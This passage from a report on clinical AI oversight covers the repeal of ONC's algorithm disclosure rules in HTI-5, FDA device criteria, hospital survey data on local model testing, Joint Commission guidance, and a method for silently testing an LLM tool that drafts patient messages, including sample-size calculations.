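In practice, who supplied the tool mattered more. LexBlog notes that the duty applied to tools supplied as part of certified software. If a record vendor built a chart summariser into its own product and the summariser met the definition, the vendor had to give its customers the 31 facts. If a hospital bought a similar summariser from a separate company and connected it to the record, HTI-1 did not require that company to disclose anything. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* reports that ONC also decided not to require a notice when these facts were unavailable for another company's tool. A doctor might therefore find no information about the tool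 and no notice that it was missing.

Record vendors called this unequal treatment "simply unacceptable". Their objection was reasonable, because hospitals need accuracy figures from other suppliers just as much as from record vendors. But it supports extending the disclosure duty at least as well as abolishing it. ONC replied that limits on its legal authority prevented it from treating similar technologies alike, so it could only make the rules equal on its own by abolishing the duty.

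### The decision to drop the requirements

ONC proposed the removal in December 2025 and finalised it in HTI-5, a rule it announced on 26 October 2026 and published two days later. HTI-5 cuts 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The decision support criterion remains, but it loses the source attributes and the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Developers also no longer have to keep this information up to date or undergo certification audits of how they watch for model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy.

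The requirements were still in force on 5 December 2026. HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a procedural review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December as the date for both the source attributes and risk management.

ONC argued mainly that the rule had no demonstrated benefit. In the proposal, it wrote that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. It also had no such evidence that the rule had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information during care.

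This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The proposal came less than a year after the attributes became available, and any logs of who opened them would belong to vendors and hospitals, which have little reason to publish those logs. The statement about clinicians came from a letter by the EHR Association, the record vendors' trade association, which later said it was still evaluating HTI-5 but was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations (EHR Association, 2026). The letter's statement about clinicians is still probably right, because few doctors will read about training data during a shift.

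In HTI-1, ONC estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. By late 2025 it had concluded that this was not happening. The ESM's history gives that conclusion some support. Eight months after the attributes became due, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 despite its weaker results. Switching takes time and local data, so the slow change doesn't prove that disclosure was useless, but there is no sign that hospitals moved quickly to better models either.

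The proposal also cited an executive order from January 2025 that required agencies to review rules tied to the previous administration's AI policy. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, so it can't be compared with the value of the source attributes alone.

### Objections and the agency's answers

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the attributes. Some commenters argued that the main readers had always been a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, not bedside clinicians. This objection is strong because ONC's best evidence concerned clinicians. A committee may read about a tool only once, before approval, but that reading can affect every patient the tool is later used on.

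According to *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026), ONC acknowledged that transparency has value, but it had not seen benefits that justified the cost, and the requirements applied to a relatively limited group of developers. ONC also argued that the burden discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

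In the same rule, ONC dropped its proposal to remove all 13 privacy and security criteria after providers raised a similar objection, warning that they would have to check for the features themselves. Small and rural providers worried most, because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract.

That reasoning seems to apply equally well to source attributes. Gayed defends the distinction by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security, whereas how a vendor explains its AI is a design choice. But buyers can't easily verify a model's accuracy either; at Michigan, doing so took a team of researchers. ONC's argument that the rule covered only some developers is stronger, because much of the market for LLM tools lies outside certified software.

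### Which tools the FDA reviews

ONC's reference to the FDA helps only with products that count as medical devices. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
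- It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

Sepsis alerts may not meet the last condition, because a clinician may not have time to check the reasoning behind them. The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, therefore treats alerts for time-critical conditions as devices. Hospitals nevertheless used such alerts before the FDA had reviewed them. The agency first authorised an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024, about six years after Epic released version 1 of the ESM.

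The 2026 revision was more lenient in other respects. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Many hospital LLM tools are less likely to count as medical devices, because the FDA looks at what the maker intends a product to do. A scribe sold for writing notes is a record-keeping tool. A general chat tool does not become a device because a clinician pastes a chart into it, as staff at the VA do. An assistant that suggests diagnoses is more likely to count as a device. It might stay exempt by linking each suggestion to the passages it used, but those links can't show a clinician what the model left out.

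Many decision-support tools in the electronic health record therefore do not go through device review. Nonalgorithmic argues that the nondiscrimination rule will be the only federal minimum standard for these tools after HTI-5. That rule concerns unfair treatment of particular groups, so it would do little about an AI scribe that invents allergies at the same rate for all patients.

### What customers and the public can find out

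After 28 December, what vendors disclose will depend mostly on contracts and goodwill. Yesil (2026) reports in *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* that Epic has promised to keep providing transparency documents. The article doesn't quote the promise or describe what the documents will contain, and a voluntary promise doesn't entitle hospitals to any specific information.

Vendors can also fill in a voluntary model card from the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The template includes much of the same information as the source attributes, such as intended use, training data, known risks and performance. Its common format makes products easier for committees to compare. But the vendor writes the answers, so a completed card is not evidence that anyone else has tested the tool.

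When developers of base models release a new model, they publish a system card, a long document that describes tests of what the model can do and how it fails, including how often it invents facts. Some cards include medical tests. OpenAI, for example, has reported results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations graded against criteria written by physicians. Anyone can read these cards, whereas in 2021 only Epic's customers could read its documents on the ESM's accuracy.

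The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores base model developers on 100 transparency items. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and developers were particularly secretive about training data. The researchers changed some of the items between those years, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

The table compares the two versions of the ESM with a typical LLM tool that a vendor built on another company's closed model. LLM products vary, and a hospital may get more information by asking.

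| Fact | ESM v1 | ESM v2 | LLM tool and its base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Customers could read the full list | Customers map the inputs to their own records; published studies describe the 66 features | Customers know which records the tool can reach, but may not see the prompt or the passages retrieved for each text |
| Formula or weights | Customers could read the formula | Hundreds of small trees at most sites would be hard to read, and tuning changes them | The base model's developer keeps the weights secret |
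| Training data | Public: about 405,000 encounters at three health systems, 2013 to 2015 | Hospitals that tune the model supply their own data | System cards give only a general description |
| Test population | Customers had Epic's reports; the public had few details | Epic's figures came from three sites | System cards describe public and internal tests, not the hospital's patients |
| Accuracy | Epic gave customers an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 | Epic gave 0.83 to 0.86, which became public through outside researchers | Base-model scores are public; the product's error rate depends on what the vendor measures and shares |
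| Known failures | Outside researchers reported the late alerts | Epic advises customers to disregard scores from before the first blood count | System cards cover general faults; outside audits found many of the product's faults |
| Version changes | The weights stayed fixed | The release has a number, but each tuned copy differs | Base models have public names; the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested gave no version number |

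LLM vendors tend to disclose less to customers than Epic did. Administrators could look up every weight in version 1 of Epic's model, but no customer can do this with a closed LLM. The loss is smaller than it appears, because a committee would learn nothing useful from reading billions of weights. It would learn more from the prompt, the retrieved passages, the version and a clearly defined error rate, all of which a vendor could supply without revealing the base model's weights.

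The public can learn more about LLMs than about proprietary prediction models such as the Epic Sepsis Model, but this information covers only the base model. A system card can show that the base model answers medical questions well, but not how often a particular AI scribe built on it records the wrong drug.

### Contract terms on testing, publication and updates

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and request them again with every model update. This is an easy first step, because vendors of certified software have already had to compile the list. A vendor of a stand-alone scribe may never have compiled it, and its response to the request would be informative.

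The right to check a vendor's disclosures is more useful to a hospital than the disclosures themselves. For an LLM tool, the hospital needs permission to run the product on its own records without showing clinicians the output, and to keep each output with its prompt and retrieved text. Without the prompt and retrieved text, a reviewer who notices that a kidney result is missing from an output can't tell whether the retrieval step failed to find it or the model omitted it. The hospital also has reason to insist on generating the test outputs itself, which Ontario's evaluators did not do.

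Hospitals need a separate contract clause allowing them to publish test results, because some software licences forbid this without the vendor's consent. A hospital that signs such a licence may learn that a tool is poor but be unable to warn others. A condition of federal certification already stops developers from restricting what customers say about certified software, including its usability, its security and users' experience. HTI-5 (ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026) doesn't list this condition among those it changes. But it is less clear how far the condition protects the publication of error rates, and it doesn't bind a scribe company whose product is uncertified.

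A clause on updates has to cover every layer of the tool, because the vendor might rewrite the prompt while keeping the same base model. A rewritten prompt may explain why message drafts became more popular in the New York study. The notice period also has to be long enough for a new test. If reviewers need two weeks to read a sample of notes, two days' notice doesn't give the hospital time to find out whether the change is safe. A right to stay on the old version during the test solves this, although the base model's developer may eventually retire that version.

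Large health systems can negotiate such terms more easily than rural hospitals. ONC accepted this point for security features but left small hospitals to bargain for source attributes. Buying jointly could give them more leverage, as long as the joint buyer gives accuracy more weight than Ontario's purchasing agency did.

### What complete disclosure would have missed

Better disclosure could have prevented some of the surprise at Michigan. If Epic's documents had stated prominently that its test treated sepsis as starting when the clinician intervened, a careful committee would have asked whether the alerts came early enough to help. But the committee could not have learned from the documents that only 20% of Michigan's sepsis patients would reach the threshold before any sign of treatment, because that depended on how quickly Michigan's doctors ordered tests and antibiotics, which Epic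 could not have known.

The same limit applies to accurate figures from a well-run test. Suppose that OHSU had received a complete and honest account of version 2 at MetroHealth, including the finding that specificity was 96% at the threshold that catches 60% of cases. OHSU's staff know that 6.4% of their own encounters involve sepsis. Using the formula for PPV, they would expect

(0.60 × 0.064) ÷ [(0.60 × 0.064) + (0.04 × 0.936)] ≈ 51%

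or about one false alert for each true one. The actual PPV at OHSU was 26%, or nearly three false alerts for each true one. Nothing in MetroHealth's figures would have been wrong. OHSU's patients without sepsis were harder to tell apart from those with it, and specificity there was only 88%.

Some faults don't exist until a hospital connects the tool to its own systems. The kidney model in Toronto failed because the hospital's new images were in a different file format. The developer could have disclosed the code, the weights and every training image without mentioning a problem it had never encountered. Similarly, an LLM tool might misread a local abbreviation, or its retrieval step might be unable to search scanned letters. A hospital can use a vendor's list of faults seen elsewhere to decide where to look first, but it will find the faults specific to its own systems only by running the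 tool on its own records.

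## What hospitals do and what accreditors ask of them

Most US hospitals that use prediction models report testing at least some of them on local data. Fewer report testing most of their models, and independent hospitals test the least. Less is known about LLM tools, because published national survey results show which hospitals use them but not which test them.

### How many hospitals test their prediction models

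The main figures come from the American Hospital Association's annual technology survey of US hospitals. The chief executive receives the survey, and the person who knows the hospital's IT best, typically the chief information officer, fills it in. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2023 answers in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from their record vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

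Hospitals were less likely to test models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Follow-up models also carry clinical risks, because a patient the model fails to flag may not get a call after going home.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a federal data brief, added the answers from 2024. By then 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their records, up from 66% a year earlier. The table covers only those hospitals:

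| Type of local evaluation | Share of models evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least a few | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy | Most or all | 63% | 71% |
| Bias | At least a few | 73% | 74% |
| Bias | Most or all | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after go-live | At least a few | Not asked | 79% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after go-live | Most or all | Not asked | 58% |

Nong's 61% is close to the share of hospitals that had tested most or all of their models in 2023, and it probably measures nearly the same thing. On that measure, accuracy testing rose by eight percentage points in a year, less than a comparison of the 61% with the 82% in the federal brief would suggest. The rise came before vendors had to supply the source attributes, so hospitals' access to that information can't explain it.

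### What a yes can mean

Hospitals reported what share of their models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". A hospital with 20 models would count toward the 82% if an analyst had once checked 50 alerts from one of them, as would a hospital that ran a silent trial of every model. The question set no minimum sample size, and for accuracy and bias it did not separate tests before launch from tests afterwards. It also did not cover what the tests found or whether the hospital changed anything as a result.

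The words "or health system" allow a rural hospital to answer yes if a larger hospital in the same system ran the test. In the nine-hospital network that Lyons and colleagues studied, the ESM's accuracy varied so much that a test at one hospital could have been a poor guide to its accuracy at another. The wording also doesn't specify who must do the evaluation, so a vendor's analysis of the hospital's data would count.

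In 2024, 15% of respondents chose "don't know" for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring. If those hospitals are in the denominator, as the totals suggest, only about 3% to 5% reported no testing. A hospital whose IT chief doesn't know whether anyone has tested its models is unlikely to have a systematic testing programme, though a clinical department may have tested a model without telling the IT office.

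Only 51% of hospitals responded to the survey in 2024. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, ownership and several other characteristics, but this can't account for hospitals that skipped the survey because they had little to report. Each hospital also counts separately, so a chain's head office may have given the same answer for many hospitals. For-profit hospitals reported nearly identical rates for accuracy, bias and monitoring (83%, 83% and 81%), while non-profit hospitals reported 72%, 55% and 56%. The similar for-profit rates could reflect a strict central policy or respondents who gave the same answer to all three questions without considering each one.

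The 79% figure for monitoring is probably the most inflated, because a single check soon after launch would count. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) describes a July meeting in Los Angeles of about 50 health system executives, academics and sponsors. They thought hospitals now handled checks before launch well, but said little about who examines a tool 18 months later. The exception was visit scribes, which were starting to get decent continuing checks. AI features that vendors switch on inside products already under contract often never reach the committee. These are impressions from one meeting, but they are consistent with the survey if much of the reported monitoring is brief.

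It is unclear how many hospitals have a governance committee for AI. In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals with predictive AI named a specific committee or task force as accountable for evaluating it. *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a slide deck from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), puts the share of health systems with a formal AI governance framework below 30% but gives no source. The two figures presumably use different definitions, and CHAI has some incentive to report a low figure because it publishes such frameworks.

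### Which hospitals adopted generative AI first

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same 2024 survey to examine LLMs built into the record. Of 2,174 hospitals, 31.5% were using one and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The researchers then counted how many of the three kinds of evaluation (accuracy, bias and monitoring) each hospital had applied to most or all of its *predictive* models:

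| Kinds of evaluation | Share of hospitals with predictive models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, no plans or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 10% | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 11% | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 47% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals that did one or two kinds of evaluation were more likely to be using generative AI than hospitals that did all three, and hospitals that did none were the least likely. Everson and colleagues conclude that hospitals with less robust evaluation were more likely to be early adopters, but this holds only among hospitals that did at least one kind of evaluation.

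The clearest difference is in when hospitals started using generative AI. Among those that already used it or soon planned to, about 78% of hospitals with one kind of evaluation had started, compared with 50% of those with all three. Adjusting for ownership, record vendor and other characteristics reduced this gap from 28 percentage points to 12. For-profit hospitals probably explain part of the reduction, because they reported a lot of testing and mostly planned to start the following year.

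The remaining 12 points could mean that careful hospitals are waiting for better evidence, or simply that testing takes time, and a survey from a single year can't show which. About 49% of hospitals with Epic record systems used generative AI, compared with 16% of those with Oracle systems. Everson and colleagues suggest that a hospital's record vendor and available money may drive adoption more than its ability to test what it adopts.

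Based on the published rates, about 47% of the hospitals that used both kinds of AI had applied all three kinds of evaluation to most of their predictive models. About 23% had applied none. Those hospitals had little experience to draw on in testing their LLM tools, though they may still have tested them.

### Use in 2025

By 2025, generative AI was more common than predictive AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI that year. This figure includes tools outside the electronic health record, which the 2024 figure left out. The share using tools built into the record rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

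| Use of generative AI in 2025 | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| Visit scribes | 73% |
| Billing codes from the chart | 45% |
| Messages to patients | 42% |
| Discharge summaries for patients | 34% |
| Chart summaries for nursing handoff | 33% |
| Chatbots for patients | 32% |
| Chart summaries when a patient moves between care settings | 26% |

The figure for scribes has some support from Epic's online listing of connected products, which doesn't depend on hospitals' own answers. Using that listing, *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) found that by June 2025 nearly two-thirds of hospitals with Epic records had installed a scribe or were installing one.

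Many of these hospitals may be running only a small pilot. Garewal cites a Deloitte report in which about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in some areas and only 2% across the whole organisation. A hospital with 20 doctors trying an AI scribe still has time to test it before the other doctors depend on it.

The questions that Richwine and colleagues published cover which tools a hospital uses and who developed them, but not whether anyone tested them. Their data show that 12% of hospitals used generative AI but no predictive AI, compared with about 1% in the 2024 data, which counted only LLMs built into the health record. For some of these hospitals, a scribe may be the first AI tool they have had to evaluate.

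### Hospitals with the least capacity

Whether a hospital belongs to a larger system matters more for testing than its size or location. These are the shares of hospitals with predictive AI that had evaluated most or all of their models in 2024, from Chang and colleagues:

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After go-live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
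| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 74% | 61% | 65% |

The gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and system members grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. Most of the change came from system members, whose rate rose from 66% to 76%. The rate for independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%, which could be chance.

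Part of the gap comes from the wording of the question, which lets a hospital in a system count a test done elsewhere in the system. But systems also have a real advantage, because a central team can write the label and the analysis once and run them on each hospital's data. An independent hospital has to find the same skills for itself. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* notes that local testing was also more common at hospitals with higher margins and at those that built their own models, which must already have people able to test one.

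Until recently, hospitals with little capacity for testing also tended to have fewer models to test. In 2024, only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of hospitals in health systems. Generative AI is changing this. In 2025, critical access hospitals were eight percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but only three points less likely to use generative AI, and the three-point gap could be due to chance. Richwine and colleagues think one reason is that AI scribes depend less on well-structured data. A small hospital can therefore install a scribe without the data staff it would need to run a sepsis model, who might also have tested the scribe.

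CHAI's slides list similar problems at community health centres, including limited IT, small compliance teams, high staff turnover and little bargaining power with vendors. These centres are clinics, but many small hospitals probably have the same problems.

### What it costs to test one tool

None of these surveys measured the cost of evaluating a tool, and the available figures cover only parts of it. Stanford's silent run of 12 models cost less than $300 in cloud services, excluding staff. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, told the Los Angeles meeting that UCLA Health's IT workforce had grown to more than 1,000, from under 300 before its 2013 switch to Epic. That count covers all IT work, so it doesn't give a cost per tool. Another leader said radiology tools had brought permanent costs for training, governance and compliance that the business case had left out.

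Testing one LLM tool might take about 117 hours of clinician time if two clinicians each read 350 drafts, about as many as in the UC Davis audit, and spend ten minutes comparing each draft with the recording or chart. Hospitals with generative AI reported about four uses of it on average, and testing all four would take about 470 hours, or nearly 12 weeks of one clinician's full-time work. The ten minutes per draft is an assumption, and the estimates exclude setting up the test and repeating it after updates.

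A system with 2,000 doctors could easily spare 470 hours. At a hospital with five, each doctor would have to give up more than two working weeks. A small hospital could test fewer drafts or start with its riskiest tool, but it would then be more likely to miss serious faults.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission sets standards for US hospitals and accredits those that meet them. In June 2025 it partnered with CHAI to bring good AI practice to more than 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025). That September the partners published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, an eight-page document on governance, privacy, monitoring, bias and training. The guidance is not binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*).

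The guidance addresses local validation most clearly in its section on bias, which says hospitals should determine whether developers have tested algorithms for the populations the tools will serve, and "ensure they are appropriately tuned and/or tested on local data". Read literally, "and/or" means a hospital could tune ESM v2 on its past patients, never test the result and still follow the guidance. A table in a JAMA article, *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), shortens the recommendation to "test on local data", which is stricter than the original.

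For tools already in use, the guidance recommends hospital policies that include "regularly validating and testing AI tools for relevant performance and reliability". It gives no interval, sample size or acceptable error rate. It recommends checking tools more often if they inform or drive clinical decisions, while tools that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks can be checked periodically".

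Under the guidance, hospitals should also consider how close a tool is to decisions about care and what could go wrong if it performs poorly. By those criteria, a scribe that records drugs and allergies belongs in the first group, at least until the hospital knows how many errors its doctors catch. A hospital could easily put a scribe in the second group, even though 5.3% of the drafts in the UC Davis audit had a fault that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

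The guidance also recommends that hospitals arrange for vendors to tell them about model changes that might call for an unplanned check, and that they consider adding AI-related incidents to the kinds they track, a category the VA's reporting form lacked. Both recommendations would help with LLM tools in particular. Hospitals may also use vendor-supplied monitoring under the guidance, which is practical for a small hospital but may leave the vendor judging its own product.

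The Joint Commission and CHAI do not mention silent trials in the document, but a guide from CHAI (2024) lists "prospective, silent evaluation" among the steps before a small pilot, and the 2026 slides repeat it. Both versions qualify local validation, but not silent evaluation, with "when applicable". The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance*, which is voluntary like the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance, recommends validation before launch, explicit thresholds for going ahead and continuous monitoring.

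### What certification covers

In June 2026 the Joint Commission began certifying hospitals for responsible use of AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the programme is voluntary and open to organisations without Joint Commission accreditation. Its standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, staff training and transparency, and monitoring and validation of safety and effectiveness. Days earlier, CHAI (2026) had released eight playbooks that hospitals can use to prepare for certification.

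The programme does not certify AI products and, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, does not evaluate whether a particular use is appropriate. These public accounts of the standards do not mention a silent trial.

Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first certificate for a health network that July. The certificate is evidence that the network has people and procedures for overseeing AI, but a patient can't infer from it how often the network's scribe records the wrong drug. This limit is reasonable because an outside body could hardly test every product at every hospital, but the quality of each local test still depends on the hospital.

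### Legal duties

Hospitals' legal duties concern discrimination and disclosure more than accuracy. The federal nondiscrimination rule issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that support patient care decisions and use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

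The ESM uses age, so a hospital has reason to check whether its errors are more common in some age groups. At Tufts, specificity was far lower for older patients than for younger ones. Comparing error rates between age groups would be a form of local validation, but the rule does not require this comparison or set a minimum accuracy. The rule is also harder to apply to an LLM chart summariser, which has no fixed list of inputs and may read a patient's age, sex and disability anywhere in the record.

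State laws add little on validation. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which legislators postponed before it took effect, also focused on discrimination. Since 2025, California has required a disclaimer on AI-written clinical messages to patients, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. None of these three laws requires a silent trial. California's exemption covers the way hospitals usually use drafted replies, and a hospital can rely on it without measuring how many errors its clinicians catch.

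## How a silent test and monitoring of an LLM tool would work

Before any clinician relies on an LLM tool, a hospital can measure how many errors its clinicians would have to catch. The method resembles a silent trial of a sepsis score, except that people have to read the output to find the errors. A tool that drafts replies to patients' messages is a good example, because clinicians answer those messages with or without the tool.

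### The task and the errors that count

The committee first writes down which messages the tool will handle, in terms specific enough to test, such as "replies to adult primary care patients about symptoms, medicines and test results." "Help with the inbox" would be too vague, because nobody could say which messages belong in the sample.

The committee then lists the errors that could harm a patient. Stanford researchers compiled 59 error codes for *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, partly by having an LLM propose codes from 1,000 real messages and a physician edit the result. A list that long helps engineers find out why drafts go wrong. For an approval decision, a short list is easier to apply consistently:

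- The draft fails to tell a patient with urgent symptoms to seek care.
- It gives a wrong drug, dose or instruction.
- It includes another patient's information.
- It states a diagnosis or result that the record doesn't support and that could change care.

Graders can record a cold tone or a rambling answer separately. Taylor and colleagues similarly kept the rating form at UC Davis very brief so that physicians could assess many notes quickly.

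The graders need to know the hospital's workflows. A Stanford physician who checked 100 drafts found far more breaches of local workflow than an automated grader had. Staff had never written some of those workflows down, so an outside reviewer would probably have missed the breaches too.

### Hidden drafts and blind grading

For a few weeks, the software drafts a reply to every eligible message and stores it with the model version, the prompt and the retrieved passages. Clinicians answer as usual without seeing the drafts. A large health system collects enough drafts within days. Stanford's record system held 246,588 message threads from a three-month period. The main limit is the reviewers' time, whereas in a sepsis test the hospital mostly waits for cases.

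A hospital could also run the tool on old messages. The Dartmouth team compared AI drafts with the replies clinicians had sent, using conversations with 10,105 patients, according to Patient Care Online (2026). This is quicker, but as in retrospective tests of risk scores, the tool must not have access to anything written after the message arrived, such as a nurse's later note about the same complaint.

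Each grader then sees the patient's message, the chart as it stood at the time, and two unlabelled replies in random order, one by the clinician and one by the tool. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* used a similar design, in which physicians rated three LLM answers and one human answer to each clinical question without knowing the sources. Hiding the source keeps graders from judging the tool more harshly or more kindly because it is a machine. The clinicians' replies provide a baseline, since some of them will also contain serious errors.

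Graders will often guess correctly which text a human wrote anyway. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* that, at University Hospital Essen in Germany, experts agreed almost perfectly on which of two discharge summaries was the human one. A hospital can ask graders to write down their guesses and check whether their scores depend on them.

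### How many drafts to read

Suppose reviewers read n drafts and find no serious error. The true error rate may still be above zero. Its 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

So 300 drafts without an error suggest an error rate below about 1%, and 100 suggest a rate below about 3%. The same equation gives the number of drafts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The table assumes that one reviewer spends five minutes on each draft, half the time assumed earlier for a visit note.

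| Purpose | Drafts to read | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|
| See at least one error if 5% of drafts have one | 59 | 5 |
| See at least one error if 1% have one | 299 | 25 |
| See at least one error if 0.1% have one | About 3,000 | 250 |
| Tell a 2% error rate from a 4% rate between two versions | About 2,280 (1,140 each) | 190 |

The last row assumes 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The number for each version is approximately

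n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. A hospital can save reading time by having both versions answer the same messages. If every message that trips up the better version also trips up the worse one, about 390 messages are enough. If the errors are unrelated, there is almost no saving.

The grading hours roughly double if graders also read the clinicians' replies, or if a second grader reads everything. It takes less time to have the second grader read only the suspected serious errors and a small random sample of the rest.

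Small samples are still useful for finding common faults. In a Stanford trial of AI-written discharge summaries, physicians gave feedback on 100 of them (Stanford University, 2026). That is easily enough to notice a fault that affects one summary in ten, but a fault that affects one in 100 would have a 37% chance of not appearing.

A random sample is also a poor test of the most dangerous error. If 2% of messages describe symptoms that need urgent care, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if the tool handles all six correctly, it could still be failing on as many as 39% of urgent messages. The hospital therefore needs a separate sample of urgent messages, perhaps ones that triage nurses had escalated. It should report the two results separately, because a combined average would not show how well the tool performs on either sample.

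### Setting the pass mark

The committee sets the pass mark before anyone grades a draft. A natural choice is to allow no serious errors in 300 drafts, but a tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would then pass only 22% of the time. Allowing up to three serious errors in about 775 drafts gives the same assurance that the rate is below 1%, and the same tool would pass 46% of the time. This larger test takes 65 hours of reading instead of 25.

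The pass mark can instead depend on how well people do the task. Duke's health system did this in a randomised trial of Scout, a tool that answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* that the trial's criteria, set in advance, limited how much worse accuracy, completeness and relevance could be with Scout. A relative mark is fairer because clinicians make mistakes too. But it requires estimating two error rates, and a tool could pass by matching a poor standard of care.

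### Release to a few users

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) argues that passing a silent test is not enough to justify a full launch, and recommends that each stage have its own acceptance criteria, named owners and a way to roll back. As with sepsis alerts, a silent test can't show what clinicians will do with the output.

This matters because clinicians may miss many errors in AI drafts. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, Ratwani, a vice president at the MedStar Health Research Institute, said that in simulations with a faulty AI draft, 75% of physicians missed the error. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a serious error, clinicians use 20% of drafts, and they miss 75% of the errors in those. Then 150 of every 100,000 messages would get a reply with a serious AI error. The real number would probably be lower,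 because clinicians tend to discard the worst drafts, but a silent test can't measure how much lower.

A hospital might therefore start with 20 volunteers for a month and have someone else read a sample of the replies they send. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited releases with stopping criteria set in advance. For example, the hospital could suspend the tool if two replies with serious errors reach patients. Volunteers are usually keener than other staff, so their results may not hold for the doctors who get the tool later.

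### Grading by another LLM

An automated grader is a second LLM instructed to check the first one's output. It receives the patient's message, the relevant parts of the record, the draft and the list of errors, and it returns a verdict with reasons. Such graders are attractive because they are fast. *Artificial Authority*, a review of them, describes one by Croxford and colleagues that scored a summary of a patient's record in 22 seconds, whereas physicians took about 10 minutes. Its scores agreed closely with the physicians' scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

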